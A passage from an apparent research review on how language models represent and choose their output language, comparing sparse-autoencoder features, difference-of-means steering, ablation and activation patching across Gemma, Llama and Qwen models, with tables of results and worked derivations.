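Deng and colleagues took the two top-ranked features for each language, removed them by directional ablation at one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. It rose much more on text in the target language than in other languages, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with features they selected without looking at any other language. The increase in loss was again almost entirely on text in the target language, with the usual exception of English, and was generally largest in the later layers.

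Part of this selectivity may come from the method. Directional ablation probably changes the model's activations a lot on French text and only a little on Japanese text, because the researchers picked features that are strong on French. If activations along the direction reach 10 in French and 0.5 in Japanese, the edit is 20 times as large on French text, and that alone might make the model's performance drop more there. Equally large edits on French text along other directions would show how much the size of the edit matters.

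Andrylie and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because they make the same edit to text in every language. For language $k$, with its set of selected features $F_k$ at a given layer, they change the MLP's output to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \sum_{i \in F_k} f_i^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength of feature $i$ anywhere in their texts. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the language and a positive one promotes it. They do this at every token and in all layers of Llama 3.2 1B at once, and measure perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the loss. With $\alpha = -0.2$, perplexity still rose mainly in the target language. Since text in the other languages had the same vector subtracted from it, the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

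They also ran the experiment with features shared by all 15 languages. At $\alpha = -0.4$, perplexity rose by between 10% and 26% in every language, for example from 40.1 to 44.1 in English and from 61.5 to 77.4 in Turkish. So whether an edit damages one language more than the rest depends on which features the researchers choose.

Suppressing neurons instead of features did less damage to the target language, and the damage spread more to other languages. This suggests an advantage for sparse autoencoders, though some of the spread may come from the selection rules, which required each feature to be specific to one language but allowed neurons that several languages shared.

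Deng and colleagues found that, in some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing two French features together affected French text more than the sum of removing each alone. One explanation is that the features carry overlapping information, so the model can still use one when the other is removed. Another is that damage grows faster than the size of the edit. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined effect of removing the French features was about equal to the sum, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that the synergy is specific to French. But those effects were mostly small, and damage that grows faster than the size of the edit would also look roughly additive when the effects are small.

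Averaging over languages can also hide a side effect. In the six layers where the second French feature is also a top Spanish one, removing the French features noticeably damaged the model's Spanish, while its Japanese hardly changed in any layer. If Spanish loss rose by 0.9 and the loss in eight other languages stayed the same, the average rise over the nine would be only 0.1. The edit would then look nearly harmless outside French, even though it had damaged the language most likely to share French's features.

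### Adding language features

With a positive $\alpha$, the edit used by Andrylie and colleagues has little effect on perplexity for text already in the target language but can greatly raise it for text in other languages. A possible explanation is that an edit toward French makes the model expect French words even when the text continues in Japanese.

Given only a marker that opens a text, the model generated 100 texts for each language and steering strength. Without steering, one of these was an English request for a Python program about trimming nails. With the German features added at $\alpha = 0.4$, the same random seed gave Python code that had English keywords but printed a German sentence about bathroom hygiene. The sentence began with "In der Badezimmer" instead of the correct "Im Badezimmer". As $\alpha$ increased, more texts contained the target language, but more were also partly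 or wholly incoherent.

A much smaller edit can be enough. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They raised its strength by the difference between its average strength on text in the target language and on the same text in English. The model then continued 500 English openings, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model to write in the target language.

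| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in target language, one feature | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Output in target language, prompt | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity in meaning, one feature | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity in meaning, prompt | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

The similarity scores compare the output with the English opening and count any output in the wrong language as 0, so a method that often fails to switch languages looks worse at preserving meaning than it is. If the same rule applied to both methods, dividing each method's score by its success rate gives the average for successful outputs: 0.46 to 0.52 for the feature and 0.74 to 0.78 for the prompt. So the feature switched the language more often, but when the prompt worked, its output stayed closer to the original. For example, in one Spanish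 output, the steered model continued the sentence above by saying that it "is the intelligence that the human being has", which is fluent but gives no reason why artificial intelligence matters.

The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because Chou and colleagues tried three features at each layer and reported the best. A language feature picked in advance would probably do worse.

They also looked at where the features' directions come from. In layer 29, one attention head (one of the parallel units that carry information between tokens) contributed far more to these directions than any other head. This held for all four languages, but only when the text was in the language that the feature tracks. This is only a correlation, but it connects the features to a part of the model that exists independently of the dictionary.

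### Features against difference vectors

The obvious alternative to steering with a feature is a difference-of-means vector (DiffMean), here between the target language and English. Wong and colleagues compared the two on a translation task in which the prompt asks for an English sentence to be translated into "a target language" without naming it, so the steering vector has to determine the output language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They also had the models answer in another language when asked questions about an English passage, and scored the overlap with the correct answer.

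| Method | Translation, Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Translation, average | Questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the language | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Selected features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| DiffMean | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| DiffMean through the autoencoder | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| DiffMean with a feature as switch | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
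| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 13.2 |

On translation, naming the language beats every kind of steering by a wide margin. On the questions, naming it does worst, even worse than doing nothing, because the models still nearly always answer in English. Wong and colleagues suggest that the long English passage makes it hard for the models to switch out of English. The models also had no training in following instructions, which probably contributes.

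The features' lead over DiffMean is small and uneven. On Llama 3.1 8B, they score 4.5 on Vietnamese and 2.7 on Dutch, where DiffMean scores 19.7 and 23.7. Over the other ten languages, they average 27.3 against DiffMean's 22.3. A vector built from a handful of features seems to work very well if they are the right ones and hardly at all otherwise. Without the filter that discards features active on gibberish, the features' score on this model falls by a factor of about 19. One advantage of the features is that they work with as few as ten sentences, all in the target language, while DiffMean in this comparison needs sentences in both languages.

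The autoencoder version of DiffMean takes the difference in every feature's average strength and decodes it. It helps to work out how this relates to the ordinary version. Every activation is its reconstruction plus its reconstruction error, so for a language $L$ and English

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{L} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{en}} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,L} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{en}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i + \left(\bar{\mathbf{e}}^{L} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}^{\text{en}}\right)$$

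where bars mark averages. The left side is DiffMean and the sum is the autoencoder version. They differ only by the part of the language difference that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If it rebuilds both languages well, the two vectors are almost the same, whatever its individual features mean. The near ties on the Gemma models are therefore no evidence that the dictionary has found the right units.

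On Llama, the two versions score 4.7 and 22.2, while a few features from the same dictionary score 23.4. The dictionary therefore contains useful language directions, so something else in the sum must be lowering the score. Perhaps the dictionary makes systematic errors when it reconstructs languages other than English, and the missing error term would have cancelled them.

### Features as a switch

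Deng and colleagues also report better steering with the help of features, but they use the features only to choose which tokens to steer. They add an ordinary difference-of-means vector to a token if the top two features for the language being replaced are active on it. This doesn't test what happens when the features themselves change.

The switch helped in most cases. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, it raised the success rate for Spanish from 82.2% to 96.2%, and it usually did less damage to other languages. But it lowered the success rate in 6 of the 27 combinations of model and language, at worst from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese on Gemma 2 2B. Switched steering was also applied at three layers, while plain steering was applied at one. Plain steering quickly got worse when applied at more layers, so the switch may help mainly by making it safe to steer at several.

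Wong and colleagues tested the switch at a single layer, as the table shows. It made almost no difference on Llama and did much worse than plain DiffMean on both Gemma models. This may be partly because their task starts from English, so the switch depends on English features, which are unusually weak.

### A comparison across 32 languages

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favorable picture of sparse autoencoders. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, and the model has to answer in a language that the steering method chooses. The score is the harmonic mean of two quantities: the share of answers in the right language, and their relevance as judged by another language model. Because it's a harmonic mean, a method that always switches the language but talks nonsense gets a score near zero. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned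 Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Average | Chinese | Japanese | Vietnamese | Georgian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 84.5 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 96.9 | 32.9 | 49.8 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 95.0 | 27.4 | 52.7 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 92.3 | 35.5 | 56.1 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| DiffMean through an autoencoder | 42.3 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
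| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 87.6 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

A prompt in the target language averages 67.3, about the same as an English prompt. Prompts score higher than every vector on languages such as Georgian and Swahili. The model can evidently write Georgian, but adding the average difference between Georgian and other text isn't a good way to make it do so.

The autoencoder version scores half as high as DiffMean. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that this may be due to reconstruction error or to poor coverage of some languages in the autoencoders' training text. The experiment adds the reconstruction error back after the edit, so the error doesn't damage the activation directly. But the steering vector lacks any part of the language difference that is in the error, as in the equation above.

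Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that autoencoders for this model were available at only five layers. DiffMean worked best at layer 20 and the autoencoder version at layer 25, so the 42-point gap reflects differences between two whole procedures and doesn't isolate the effect of using sparse features. The comparison also doesn't test changing a few selected features and leaving the rest alone, the approach that worked for Chou and colleagues and for Wong and colleagues.

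A feature could be an excellent detector of French and still be a poor way to make the model produce it. The linear probe and linear discriminant analysis show a similar gap. Both look for the direction that best tells languages apart, but both score low on steering. From layer 14 onwards, probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy, yet pushing along their directions steers badly. Suppose French and English activations differ by 3 on one number, with a standard deviation of 3 within each language, and by 0.1 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second number separates the languages far better, so linear discriminant analysis relies on it almost entirely. But a push along that direction barely changes the first number, which holds almost all of the difference between the languages.

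### Steering along one dense direction

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) asks how much control a single direction gives without a dictionary. For each pair of languages, he uses principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which activations vary most, then keeps the one that best separates the two languages. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation along this direction by the average distance between the two languages.

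In Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model from Alibaba, pushing along the language axis from English towards Chinese at layer 18 with $\alpha = 5$ made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese. A random push of the same size produced 2.7%. Pushing from Chinese towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. The method also worked on Llama, Gemma and Granite models, though the best layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction within a pair. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that included English.

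Removing the axis in the same Qwen model, by setting the position on it to its average, barely changed the output when done at the early and middle layers. It mattered only at the last layer, where it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. So pushing along the axis at layer 18 is enough to change the language, but the model doesn't need the axis at that layer to keep writing Chinese. It may hold the same information in other directions, or later layers may recover it from earlier tokens. Srivastav concludes that the axis is a useful part of a broader representation of language.

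He also measured the steering's other effects. On 200 school-level science questions, the Qwen model got 92.0% right when unsteered. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98.0% of the time and lowered its score to 80.5%. Most of that loss came from answers in an invalid format, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Prompting for Chinese gave a score of 85.5%, but only 70.5% of those responses contained Chinese reasoning. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese, the highest rate of any setting, but none contained a valid answer.

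### Dictionaries trained on many languages

Most public autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, so their poor results on other languages may be weak evidence about the method in general. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this by comparing autoencoders trained only on English Wikipedia with others trained on an even mixture of 21 languages, using the same amount of text, architecture and training settings. On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual autoencoders steered better on every measure, in both translation and summarization. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller and mostly in the quality of the output. The paper only tests steering towards languages other than English, so it remains unclear whether multilingual autoencoders would have clear English features.

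The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer before doing any steering. At each layer, it computes a vector for every language, correlates the vectors with one another, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting matrix. The share belonging to the largest,

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

measures how far the languages share one common direction, and $1 - f$ serves as a measure of how separate they are. The rule picks layers where the two are equal. Since one is defined as 1 minus the other, this just means $f = 0.5$, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes the cutoff as a working definition that may not be the best one.

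The rule selected layers 14 and 23 of Gemma 2 9B and layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and steering towards a language other than the prompt's worked best near those layers. But Chou and colleagues got their best results for Spanish and French on the same Gemma model at layers 29 to 36, though they also saw a marked improvement at layer 23. The best layer seems to depend partly on the steering method and the task.

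No layer of Llama Scope, the public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, was suitable under the rule. Languages were less separated in its features than in the original activations, and steering with it had almost no effect. Yet Wong and colleagues got good results in most languages from a few selected Llama Scope features. The failure therefore seems to come from combining all the features into one vector, not from a complete lack of language features in the dictionary.

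### Why successful steering doesn't identify the unit

Making the same edit on text in every language mainly damages one language, and steering by the same amount in a random direction doesn't change the output language. These experiments show that the directions matter, but not that a sparse autoencoder has found the unit the model uses.

Suppose that the model reads its output language from a single direction $\mathbf{u}$, and a researcher steers along another direction $\mathbf{v}$, both of length one. A push of size $\alpha$ along $\mathbf{v}$ moves the activation along $\mathbf{u}$ by

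$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

If the overlap $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is 0.5, a push along $\mathbf{v}$ that is twice as large moves the activation as far along $\mathbf{u}$ as steering along $\mathbf{u}$ itself. Many directions overlap with $\mathbf{u}$ that much, and all of them could switch the language. Random directions overlap far less, typically by about 1/45 in Srivastav's Qwen model, so a random push with $\alpha = 5$ moves the activation along the language axis by only about a ninth of the distance between the languages. The random push's failure to produce Chinese shows that not every large disturbance does so, but it doesn't distinguish the right direction from others that merely overlap with it.

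DiffMean's success is not evidence against features either. If the model represents a language as one direction, a good feature and a good difference vector should both lie close to it and steer equally well. If the model uses several directions for French, DiffMean can combine all of them, while a single feature has only one.

Side effects are more informative. In the example with an overlap of 0.5, the doubled push also moves the activation by $2\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 1.7$ units in directions unrelated to $\mathbf{u}$ for every unit along it. A vector closer to the model's own direction should therefore do less unrelated damage for the same change of language. Wong and colleagues come closest to testing this, using a translation score that rewards both the right language and a good translation. Selected features score 1.3 points higher than DiffMean on average, but much lower on Vietnamese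 and Dutch in one of the three models.

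## Is the choice of output language carried by a few features?

The steering experiments make a model use a particular language, but they don't show how the output language is determined without steering. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) traced that choice using translation prompts, then tested whether a few sparse features carry it. Copying one whole activation usually switched the output to English, while adding or removing features at the same place had no measurable effect. The experiment's design makes this null result weaker evidence against language features than it seems.

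### The same sentence in two directions

Qian and Scherrer worked mainly with the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, in the version without instruction training. They took sentences that exist in many languages and kept those that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, the model's translations of 550 sentences scored at least 0.9 on an automatic quality measure from Hindi into English, but below 0.5 from Kashmiri into English. The sentences mean the same in both cases, so only the languages differ. They built 22 such pairs of directions, of which seven share a target language, nine share a source language, and six share neither.

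Each prompt has five sample translations, then the sentence to translate, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer copied the residual-stream activation at that colon from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. They did this only while the model predicted the first token of its answer. After that the model ran normally, though later tokens could still attend to the patched colon.

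A patch like this could carry over the meaning of the sentence, the output language or both. To tell these apart, they compared four donors:

| Donor | Activation that the failing run gets | Content it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | from the successful run on the same sentence | this sentence |
| Shuffled | from a successful run on a different sentence | the wrong sentence |
| Mean | the average over all successful runs | none in particular |
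| Mean difference | its own, plus the successful average minus the failing average | none in particular |

Only the matched donor should produce an effect that depends on the meaning of the sentence, whereas all four should produce one that depends only on the language. Adding the mean difference also tests whether a single vector is enough, since it leaves the rest of the failing run's activation in place.

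### English first, then content, then other languages

In six of the pairs, the failing run was supposed to write Chinese, Russian or Norwegian, and the donors came from translations into English. Patching before layer 15 did almost nothing. With every donor, the output's similarity to the correct English translation, measured by chrF++ (overlap in characters and words), rose from 5.8–8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5–31.8 points at layer 16. Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the outputs ended up in English. The donor's sentence made no difference, and adding one vector worked as well as patching in a whole activation.

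Content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. In the pairs that share a target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor made it 2.35 points worse. The change was clearer in a reading test with four answer options, where accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

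Donors from translations into most other languages worked only from about layers 22 to 24, and less often. At most 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The layer number for the closely related languages therefore rests on few outputs (about 18 of the 148 Nynorsk sentences). But it agrees with a check that involved no patching, in which Qian and Scherrer applied the model's final prediction step to its intermediate activations (the logit lens). On prompts for Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5–10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

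The order was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | layer 16 | layer 18 | layer 13 |
| Content | layer 17 | layer 19 | layer 14 |
| Closely related target language | layer 24 | layer 28 | layer 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the switch to English | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

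In Llama, the switch builds gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the right sentence already helps a little at layer 13, so the stages overlap more.

An earlier experiment on Llama 2 7B also found that the model determines the output language in earlier layers than the content. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation from a prompt for translating "book" into Italian and copied it into a prompt for translating "lemon" into Chinese. When they copied it at layers 12 to 16, the model answered with the Italian word for lemon. From layer 17 on, it answered with the Italian word for book. But the order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite.

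Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default towards English. But if every prompt produced the same default at layer 16, copying it from one prompt to another would change nothing. The activations on prompts for English must already differ from those on prompts for Chinese. The early group also includes other high-resource languages in the Latin alphabet, which among these pairs means German, so it isn't quite right that the model separates English from everything else by layer 16 and works out which other language it needs later.

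Part of the switch may also be a fallback to English when something disturbs the instruction. Srivastav found that in some larger Qwen models, random pushes of matched size also moved Chinese output noticeably towards English. The four donors can't rule this out, because they all come from prompts that ask for English. A random vector of the same length as the mean difference would be a useful fifth donor.

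### Testing the features

For the sparse test, Qian and Scherrer used a public autoencoder for Gemma 3 with 262,000 features, of which about 100 to 150 are active on the final token. They first asked how much of the switching direction the highest-ranked features can account for. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the mean difference between successful and failing runs, and let the columns of $X_k$ be the decoder directions of the top $k$ features. Then

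$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \lVert \mathbf{r} - X_k\boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

The weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ give the weighted sum of these features that is closest to $\mathbf{r}$, and $R_k^2$ is the fraction of the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$ that this sum accounts for. For example, if $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$ and the only feature is $(1, 0)$, the closest sum is $(3, 0)$, and $R^2 = 1 - 16/25 = 0.36$.

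With 50 features, the share was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. It was lowest at layer 15, where patching starts to switch the output to English, although the spread between pairs there was wide (±0.27). Using 100 features raised the share at layer 15 only to 0.54.

They then edited the features directly. At each layer they picked three to seven features, after checking by hand that the top activating examples fitted the language. They subtracted the features of the original target language, added those of English, or did both. In these runs, patching from the matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced English in 76–97% of outputs. The sparse edits produced English in 0–5%, the same as with no patch. Using a smaller dictionary, sets of up to 100 features or edits four times as strong didn't help.

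None of the small feature sets tested carries the switch, but the dictionary does capture part of it. The fitted combination of 50 features covers 48% of $\mathbf{r}$, while 50 random directions in a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions would cover only about $50/2560 \approx 2\%$. The combination's cosine similarity with $\mathbf{r}$ is $\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.69$. Adding a larger multiple of a direction can often make up for a partial match like this, so adding the fitted combination, scaled up, would test the 50 features more directly.

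For closely related languages, the results are the other way round:

| | Switch to English | Nynorsk to Swedish, Ukrainian to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15–16 | 24–25 |
| Share of the direction covered by 50 features | 0.48–0.54 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Outputs that switch, matched donor | 76–97% | 6–7% |
| Outputs that switch, sparse features | 0–5% | no more than with the matched donor |
| Outputs in that language with no patch | 0–5% | 0–3% |

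A few dozen features describe the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk almost completely, yet changing them at the last token hardly affects which of the two the model writes. Qian and Scherrer conclude that how sparsely a dictionary represents a distinction is independent of whether that distinction has an effect at the last token.

The two columns aren't equally informative about features. In the Swedish and Russian cases, even the complete activation from the successful run fails to switch the language at that token and layer, so no feature could be expected to do better there. In the English case, the token and layer are suitable, but sparse autoencoders have found the fewest and weakest features for English. Removing the original language's features also failed, which is harder to attribute to the weakness of English features. Switching from Khmer to Chinese would be a better test,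 because whole activations work there in up to 44% of cases and the added language isn't English.

### One token, one layer, one dictionary

The first word of a translation may explain much of the contrast between English and Swedish. Once a model has generated "The", English is the obvious continuation, but many Swedish sentences begin with a word that Norwegian also uses, such as "Det". The patch acts only on the first prediction, and after that the model can attend to "Nynorsk" in the prompt. Patching at every generated token would show whether the activation lacks the information or was just applied at too few tokens.

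The information could also be at a different token. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that reads images as well as text, to name the letter inside a given shape. Patching the final colon changed almost no answers up to layer 20. By then, the model had already identified the relevant part of the image and stored the result at the token that names the shape. Attention heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, copied it to the colon. Patching only the colon would therefore make the whole step seem to happen several layers too late. Gandikota and colleagues also found a few attention heads in the late layers that pick up the language of the prompt, after which the last MLPs produce the word in that language. If Gemma 3 works similarly, a patch at layer 24 would come before part of the language choice.

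The dictionary limits the experiment too. Qian and Scherrer measure its accuracy as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}$$

which was 0.90–0.96 for Gemma, 0.45–0.73 for Qwen and 0.26–0.55 for Llama. In Llama the error is therefore about half to three quarters as long as the activation itself, and they did not run the sparse test there. On Qwen the sparse edits failed as they had on Gemma, but with errors that large it's hard to say why.

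Even a fidelity of 0.95 can miss much of the language difference, because it compares the error with the whole activation, and the language difference may be a small part of that. If an activation has length 100 and the difference between English and Chinese prompts has length 10, a fidelity of 0.95 allows an error of length 5, enough to hide half of the difference.

Another of their experiments almost settles whether the switch is in the features or in the error. They divided the features active in the successful runs into shared ones, active in at least 90% of a pair's sentences, and ones specific to a sentence. They then subtracted the specific ones from the donor and patched in what was left:

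$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{denoised}} = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in \text{specific}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

At layer 16, this "denoised" vector put an average of 82% of outputs into English across the six pairs, compared with 69% for the full matched activation. Subtracting an equal amount of randomly chosen features instead lowered the average to 53%. From layer 17 on, the denoised vector gave worse translations than the full activation, as expected if the specific features carry content. The division into shared and specific features therefore captures something that the model's later layers depend on.

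But the denoised vector keeps both the shared features and the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$, so the result doesn't show which of them carries the switch. It could be shared features that a check by hand would miss because they are active on nearly every prompt and their top examples don't look specific to any language. It could also be something in the error that the dictionary never learned. Patching in the shared features without the error, and then the error without the shared features, would separate these explanations.

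### Marking a language and deciding on one

These findings may be compatible with the ablation results, where removing two French features damaged the model's French and little else. Deng and colleagues edited every token of a running text and measured the loss, while Qian and Scherrer edited one token of a template and measured which language came out. A feature can affect the loss without affecting the choice of language. If removing a French feature lowers the probability of the correct next word from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss on that word rises by $\ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.51$. The model may still give nearly all its probability to French words, but be worse at predicting which one comes next.

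Tests on running text also can't distinguish the language a model reads from the language it writes, because the two are the same there, while in translation they differ. A feature could mark the language of the text so far, and help the model predict that text, without determining the language of the answer. The Spanish feature in the code-switching experiment fits this role well, since it became more active on French nouns after a Spanish beginning. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar gap between loss and behaviour. Suppressing language features in the middle layers made almost no difference on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

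Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, draw a more general version of this distinction. They call a feature an input feature if the tokens that activate it are the ones its direction promotes, and an output feature if pushing strongly on it makes the model produce those tokens. Of 6,800 randomly sampled features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", but pushing on it moderately has no clear effect, and pushing hard makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 never has "hair" among its most activating tokens, yet pushing on it makes the model write about hair. Steering only with features that scored well on output gave results on a standard steering benchmark two to three times as good as those previously reported for sparse autoencoders.

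Their scores concern particular words, so they don't directly classify language features, but how the scores vary with depth may help here. Output scores were close to zero in the first half of the model and high in the last third. The switch to English that Qian and Scherrer reported happens just before the halfway point of Gemma 3, while the single features Chou and colleagues used to steer Gemma 2 worked best well past that model's halfway point.

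A feature that only marks a language could also change the output more easily when the model was continuing an English opening with no language instruction. If an edit makes the model treat the opening as French, the model would normally continue in French. Qian and Scherrer's prompts name the target language and give five examples of it, so a feature that only marks the language of the text so far may have little influence. Raising a French feature while the prompt asks for German would show whether the feature can override an instruction.

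A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a feature but misdescribe the effect of steering with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered with features whose top examples were chatbot-style statements about being an AI. This produced a contemplative tone in one model and a "we" voice in another.

Single features can influence a decision from the last token of a prompt, though. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are active on translation prompts regardless of the languages involved. They found 22 in Gemma 2 2B and 22 in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, and edited each at the last prompt token. In each model, only one feature clearly improved translation when doubled in strength and worsened it when removed. Removing another feature in Gemma 3 lowered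 translation quality by 10 to 20 points, but doubling its strength also made translation worse.

Gemma 2 failed to produce a Chinese translation of English text 35.6% of the time. Doubling the one effective feature reduced the failure rate to 21.9%, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9%, often because the model commented on the text in English instead. In Gemma 3, the failure rate was 10.6%, and the same edits changed it to 7.5% and 18.3%. Nguyen and colleagues tested the features in 23 language combinations, with targets including Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Vietnamese and English, and the effect was nearly always in the same direction. These features therefore help determine whether the model translates at all, but something else must determine the target language.

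## Does the model keep language apart from meaning?

A model that writes both French and English could work in two ways. It could settle what to say in a form common to both languages and choose the words late. Or it could have separate French and English machinery all the way through, so that the French and English ideas of "opposite" have nothing in common inside it. In the first case,

$$\text{word} = g(\text{meaning}, \text{language})$$

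and a researcher should be able to change one of the two inputs and leave the other alone. Language would then behave like a variable in the model's computation. Steering only partly tests this, because it often changes the language at some cost to the content.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The most detailed test is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese, and traced how the model produced "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big".

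They did the tracing on a substitute for the model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in an ordinary transcoder helps predict the output of one MLP, while a feature here reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

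where $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers freeze the model's attention patterns and add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. The direct influence of one feature on another is then just its strength times a fixed weight. They draw these influences as a graph, prune the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

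The graphs for all three languages have features for smallness at the word "small" and features for antonyms at the last token. Together these lead to features for largeness that are active in many languages. Separately, features such as "opening quotation mark in French" track the language of the text and activate features that promote the French word. The three computations overlap heavily but are not identical. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

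Lindsey and colleagues then changed the operation (antonym), the operand (small) and the language one at a time. For each change, they suppressed the features for the old value and switched on features for the new one. The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts, even when they were added to prompts in other languages.

| Swap | Strength of old and new features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
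|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | large | grand | "big" in Chinese |
| Antonym to synonym | −5× and 6× | little | minuscule | "tiny" in Chinese |
| Small to hot | −0.5× and 1.5× | cold | froid | "cold" in Chinese |
| Language | −5× and 6× | "big" in Chinese | big | grand |

The French prompt with English "synonym" features is the most convincing case. "Minuscule" is what $g$ predicts if the operation is independent of the language, and it is neither the model's original answer to the French prompt nor anything the English prompt would produce.

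The strengths used in the swaps are less convincing. An exact swap would set the old features to 0 and the new ones to 1×, their strength on the prompt they came from. The operand swap is close to that, but the other two are far outside the normal range. The synonym swap started to work at about 4× in each language. Perhaps the features carry only part of the signal, and the edit has to be large to outweigh the part that stays the same. If so, it is closer to steering than to an interchange intervention.

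The language swap also can't separate the language the model reads from the language it writes. The two differ in translation prompts, and Qian and Scherrer's sparse edits failed on those.

### What the replacement model can't show

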